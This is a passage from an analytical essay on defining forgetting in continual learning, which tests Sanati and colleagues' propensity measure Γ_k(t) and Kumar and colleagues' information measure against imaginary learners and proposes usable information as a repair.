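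These solutions require the learner to know exactly how the quantities change, which nobody knows for the data that large networks train on. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published estimates of both forgetting and implasticity for a large network. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that a learner's information is difficult to measure or limit outside simple cases. They instead use algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. This applies to a single history, whereas mutual information is an average over all possible histories.

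No program can calculate algorithmic complexity in general, so their experiments use prediction error instead. They compare the error of a network that keeps learning with that of one that stops, and treat the difference as the benefit of continual learning. Deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain this benefit, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew. The difference in error combines what a network retains with what it newly learns, so it can't be used to estimate forgetting.

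Other recent work focuses on how learners take up new information. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines plasticity as how much a learner's observations influence what it does, measured by generalized directed information. An observation can influence a learner without improving its predictions, so high plasticity in this sense doesn't guarantee low implasticity. *Local Redundancy* (2026) proposes an information-theoretic measure of plasticity based on memorizing synthetic data.

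A rough estimate of forgetting may still be possible, because researchers can keep a copy of a network from before an update. They could train one program to predict later data from the updated network and the new observation, and a second to predict the same data from both of those and the old copy. If the second program predicted better, the network had probably lost something useful in the update. But neither program would extract everything in the weights, so the estimate would count some knowledge as lost when the updated network still held it in a form the first program couldn't extract.

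## Do the two definitions meet the criteria in hard cases?

In an appendix, Sanati and colleagues describe twelve imaginary learners and say whether each one forgets. They chose cases that a careless definition would misclassify, so the cases are also a fair test of Kumar and colleagues' information measure.

Sanati and colleagues call the size of a learner's departure from self-consistency its propensity to forget, Γ_k(t). To calculate it, a researcher makes many copies of the learner. Each copy draws an outcome at random from its own predictions, trains on it as if it had really happened, and repeats this k times. If q is the original learner's forecast of everything from step t + k onwards, and q*_k is the average of the copies' forecasts, then

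Γ_k(t) = D(q ‖ q*_k).

D measures how far apart the two forecasts are. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes drawn from q with a code designed for q*_k. The learner is self-consistent if Γ_k(t) is zero. The information measure, I(future; U_{t−1} | U_t, O_t), is how much information about the future the old state adds to the new state and the latest observation.

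### Seven learners

The "published verdict" column gives what Sanati and colleagues say about seven of the learners. The other two columns come from applying each formula to the case.

| Learner | Published verdict | Γ_k(t), derived | Information measure, derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates | Doesn't forget | Zero | Zero |
| Stores five bits and drops the oldest to make room | Forgets | 5 bits after five random writes | Up to 1 bit per write, if the dropped bit matters later |
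| Sees a tail after ten heads | Doesn't forget | Zero, if it follows Bayes' rule | Zero |
| Clock | Doesn't forget | Above zero if its forecasts stand still, zero if they tick | Zero |
| Flips its answers at every step | Doesn't forget | Above zero if its forecasts leave out the flips, zero if they include them | Zero |
| Classifier with swapped labels | Forgets (an earlier version says it doesn't) | Zero, unless its own updates cause swaps that its forecasts leave out | At most 1 bit |
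| Can no longer read digits it never trained on | Forgets | Unclear from the lost ability alone | Above zero, if digits will come up and the new weights hold less information about them |

The two definitions agree about a learner that never updates. Kumar and colleagues also have a term for what this learner fails to learn, which Sanati and colleagues leave for future work.

By both definitions, the coin program also forgets nothing when a surprising tail follows ten heads. After the ten heads, it has counts of 11 and 1 and gives heads a probability of 11/12. In the simulation, a head raises this to 12/13 and a tail lowers it to 11/13, so the average is 11/12 × 12/13 + 1/12 × 11/13 = 11/12. When a real tail lowers the probability from about 92 percent to 85 percent, that change was already included in the average. The information measure is zero because the old counts can be recovered from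 the new counts and the last toss.

The five-bit store returns whichever of its bits someone asks for. Suppose it receives random new bits from outside. After five writes, about one copy in 32 matches the original contents by chance. The original gave each answer with probability 1, so the divergence is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. The heavily trained language models of Marek and colleagues, which could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, may be a real counterpart.

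### Learners that change on schedule

A clock that moves from 12:00 to 12:01 has lost nothing, since anyone who reads 12:01 can work out what it showed a minute earlier. Sanati and colleagues agree that the clock doesn't forget, but their definition doesn't easily give this result. They distinguish learning, when any part of the state may change, from forecasting, when only parts that don't affect predictions may change. A clock showing 12:00 would therefore forecast 12:00 for every later minute. One simulated tick would change that forecast to 12:01, so the clock would count as forgetting at every tick.

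The explanation of the verdict also changed between versions. The earlier version says that the clock believes time has stopped, so the simulated updates don't move it. The later version says that the clock moves in the simulation just as it does in real learning. That works if the clock's forecasts can also advance with time, because it then forecasts 12:05 for five minutes past twelve both before and after the simulated updates. Letting learners update within their forecasts would also support the verdict on the learner that flips its answers. It fits the paper's proof that exact Bayesian learners don't forget, since the coin program's forecast of two heads in a row has to allow for what it would learn from the first head. So the problem is probably in how the paper states one condition, rather than in the underlying idea.

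### A swap that anyone can undo

A harder case is the classifier with swapped labels, which calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat but can still tell them apart perfectly. An earlier version of the paper concludes that this classifier has forgotten nothing, while the later version concludes that it has forgotten, because its predictions change when the swap happens. But the learner that flips its answers makes the same swap at every step, and Sanati and colleagues say it doesn't forget. These last two verdicts are compatible only if the flipping learner foresees its flips and the classifier doesn't foresee its swap.

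The result also depends on what causes the swap, because Γ_k(t) reflects only the learner's own updates. If an engineer crosses the labels by hand, the copies made beforehand never go through the swap, and the copies made afterwards treat the crossed labels as correct, so Γ_k(t) can be zero both before and after the swap. The published verdict follows only if the updates themselves sometimes cross the labels. If the classifier gives a 99 percent probability that a picture shows a cat, and each update has a one in ten chance of crossing the labels, the average probability across the copies after one step will be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 89 percent.

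A divergence between predictions also overstates how much information is lost. For that one picture, the KL divergence between the classifier before and after a swap is 0.98 × log₂ 99, about 6.5 bits, and every other picture adds to the total. But knowing whether the labels are swapped, a single yes-or-no answer, is enough to correct the predictions for all the pictures, so the information measure can't exceed 1 bit. It is zero if the swap leaves a record. Even if someone shuffled the labels of ten classes at random, about 22 bits would be enough to identify which of the 3.6 million possible orders they had used.

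Sanati and colleagues emphasize abilities, so they could reply that this classifier can no longer name a cat. But that reply conflicts with their own criterion that forgetting is different from giving incorrect outputs.

They could also appeal to an earlier wording of their fourth criterion, which limits forgetting to losses "resulting from the learner's adaptations". An engineer's swap would then not count as forgetting. But that wording would also exclude the fault that halved the coin program's counts, and amnesia caused by a blow to the head, though most people would say that someone with such amnesia has forgotten things.

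### What a surprise can destroy

The copies train only on outcomes the learner expects, so Γ_k(t) can miss a loss that only an unexpected outcome would cause. Suppose the coin program follows Bayes' rule after heads and tails, but resets both counts to 1 if the coin lands on its edge. The program gives this last outcome a probability of zero, so no copy ever draws it, and Γ_k(t) is zero for every k.

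Then the coin lands on its edge, and the program resets its counts to 1 and 1. If the counts were 8 and 4, the reset destroys about 0.9 bits of information about the coin's bias, measured relative to what the program assumed before the first toss. Γ_k(t) is still zero afterwards, because a program with counts of 1 and 1 is just as self-consistent as one with counts of 8 and 4.

The information measure includes the reset, but only as part of an average. If the designer thinks the coin has one chance in a thousand of landing on its edge, the measure comes to about 0.001 bits after ten tosses. This figure fairly describes the risk, but it doesn't show what the program lost when the reset happened.

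The verdict on the unseen digits has a related problem. Sanati and colleagues say that the network has forgotten because its predictions about the digits change. But a change in predictions after real training isn't enough under their definition; otherwise the coin program would forget whenever it saw a tail. Forgetting depends on how the copies change when they train on their own answers. A network that reads 98 percent of digits correctly might train on its own answers for a long time with little effect, and still lose that ability soon after it starts training on photographs of clothes. We can't tell from the lost ability whether Γ_k(t) was high beforehand.

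A defender can point out that a propensity is different from an event. Glass is fragile before anything hits it, and we don't expect a measure of fragility to count the broken pieces. Γ_k(t) also jumped in the group's experiments when training moved on to new classes, so in practice it can respond to a surprise once the network begins to train on it. This may be because the group trained with Adam, which keeps a running average of recent changes and so would keep pushing the copies in the new direction for a while, even if they trained only on their own answers.

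But this defence does not define what a learner actually forgot at a particular update. To define that, we would have to compare the learner with one that received the same observation and lost nothing, and nobody can do this exactly for a large network.

An earlier version of the paper also leaves forgetting undefined whenever the learner briefly has no coherent forecast. Its examples are resetting a policy, which is a program's rule for choosing actions, and resetting a memory buffer. A learner could lose a great deal at those moments.

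### The same learner in two offices

Suppose two offices each have a five-bit store with the same contents, and both stores drop their oldest bit today. A clerk in the first office will ask for that bit tomorrow, but nobody in the second office ever will. By the information measure, the first store forgets one bit and the second forgets nothing, although the stores are identical and did the same thing. This conflicts with the criterion that forgetting is a property of the learner.

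The measure is also hard to use in practice because it requires probabilities for everything the learner might observe. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a designer typically can't write these down in real applications.

They might not mind the conflict, since they aim to design better learners with limited resources, not to define forgetting in general. For a general definition, we could fix the list of questions in advance and use the same list wherever the learner is. If the list includes the oldest bit, both stores have forgotten it. We would still have to choose the questions, but the choice would no longer depend on what the clerk does tomorrow.

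Γ_k(t) also depends on the outside world, though less. A classifier predicts labels but not which pictures it will see next, so the copies need pictures from elsewhere. Sanati and colleagues take them from held-out data. The same network could have a low propensity to forget when those pictures are digits and a high one when they are photographs. In their experiments with programs that learn from reward, the copies have to interact with the program's environment.

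A language model can avoid most of this dependence because it can write the questions as well as the answers. Marek and colleagues protected a lightly trained model's English with text the model had generated, which suggests that a model's own text covers much of what it has learned.

### Information that nobody can extract

The information measure assumes that the learner makes ideal use of its state, however long the calculation would take. By this measure, the coin program that encrypted its counts and lost the key has forgotten nothing, even though it can now only guess. For a similar reason, a learner that stores its state with unlimited precision never forgets.

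Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to repair this. They give the example of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set of allowed prediction methods, V. Each method f takes X, or nothing at all, and returns probabilities for Y. Then

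H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average without X. So I_V(X → Y), the usable information, is how much X improves the best prediction that V allows. The definition's one condition is that anyone who may use X may also ignore it, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a certain fixed size, it equals the amount of variance that a linear regression explains.

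To apply this to forgetting, we need the usable information that the old state adds to the new state and the observation:

H_V(future | U_t, O_t) − H_V(future | U_{t−1}, U_t, O_t).

Other researchers already use conditional measures of this kind. *Data Checklist* (2024) attributes the idea to a 2021 paper, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to measure what one representation offers beyond another. Suppose the program that stored the train's platform encrypts it and loses the key. If no method in V can break the encryption, the first term is 1 bit. The second is zero, because the old state contains the platform unencrypted. The program has forgotten 1 bit, whereas Shannon's measure gives zero.

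Whether swapping the labels counts as a loss then depends on which methods of getting answers out of the classifier's state are in V. It is a loss if V contains only the classifier's own method, but not if V also contains that method with its answers reversed. The recovery tests on neural networks differ in much the same way, since a new prompt, a linear probe and a short retraining are different methods of getting answers out of a network's state.

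However, a more powerful set of methods can also reveal more forgetting. If a program deletes an encrypted note, a V with codebreaking shows a loss, while a V without it shows none, because the note was already useless without a way to decrypt it.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than Shannon's measure, which is notoriously hard to estimate for complex data. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error in estimating usable information when V is simple enough. The limit is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it.

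Under this repair, a learner could gain information just by reorganizing its notes, because calculation can create usable information, as decryption does. This may seem natural to anyone who has worked through algebra. But forgetting and implasticity might no longer add up to the prediction error. The proof that they do assumes that a summary of the learner's history can't add anything to the history itself. A summary can add usable information, because it can make the same facts much easier to use. Usable information still depends on the future, so the repair doesn't help with the two offices.

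### What each measure needs

| Measure | The learner's state | Data | Extra training | Model of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | Not needed | Old questions with answers | None | None |
| Retraining test | One copy | Old questions with answers, some kept back for the test | A little, plus a comparison learner | None |
| Γ_k(t) | Many complete copies | Inputs without answers, unless the learner generates its own | k steps for every copy | Only for what the learner doesn't predict |
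| Information measure | Old and new states | None, if the probabilities are known | None | Probabilities for the whole future |
| Usable information | Old and new states | Many examples of later observations | Enough to fit the prediction methods | None beyond the examples |

Γ_k(t) can be measured without knowing the right answers, but it takes a lot of computing. Sanati and colleagues used 1,000 copies with 40 steps each, or 40,000 training steps for a single value. That is nearly two thirds of the 62,500 steps that Zheng and colleagues planned for all their training on new people. A researcher could use fewer copies and accept a noisier estimate.

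Each copy must include everything that affects later updates, including any past data the update rule uses. For a program that learns from reward, this means the main network, a second network that supplies its training targets, and a buffer of past experience.

The values are also hard to compare between different kinds of learner. Sanati and colleagues use the KL divergence for classifiers, but for generative models they use a measure of the difference between samples, which is on a different scale. In an earlier version of the paper, they accept that the absolute values mean little outside their own domain and recommend looking at how the values rise and fall during training. So we can't yet use Γ_k(t) to determine whether an image generator forgets more than a digit classifier.

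### One definition or several?

No published review or detailed criticism of the definition by Sanati and colleagues seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so they have not publicly replied to these objections. They do treat forgetting as one thing, writing that all losses of acquired knowledge "reflect the same underlying process", whatever each field calls them.

It is hard to accept that the same process occurs in both cases, and saying so would explain little. The classifier with crossed labels needs one bit to recover completely, while the five-bit store can't recover a dropped bit unless somebody supplies it again.

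A single measure also cannot satisfy all four criteria if we read "information" in Shannon's sense. The encrypted coin program keeps the information but loses the ability, so we break one of the criteria whether or not we say it has forgotten.

Reading "information" as usable information removes this conflict. A researcher can then specify which questions the learner should be able to answer and which extraction methods are allowed, and count the answers that those methods could get from the old state but can't get from the new state and the observation together. This covers lost facts and lost abilities, as well as erased and hidden knowledge, which differ in how powerful the methods must be for the loss to disappear. By this measure, the coin program forgets nothing when it sees a tail, because everything that could be extracted from its old counts can still be extracted from its new counts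 and the toss. For a real network, though, it may be hard to find methods that combine the new state with the observation this well.

The drawback is that we can't say how much a learner forgot until we specify the questions and methods. This seems acceptable, since tests of human memory also depend on the choice of cues.

A propensity to forget still needs a separate name from forgetting, because a learner can have one without the other. The coin program that resets when the coin lands on its edge has a propensity of zero on the data it predicts, but it can lose everything it has learned in one toss. A network can have a high propensity and lose nothing if its owner stops training before the next update.
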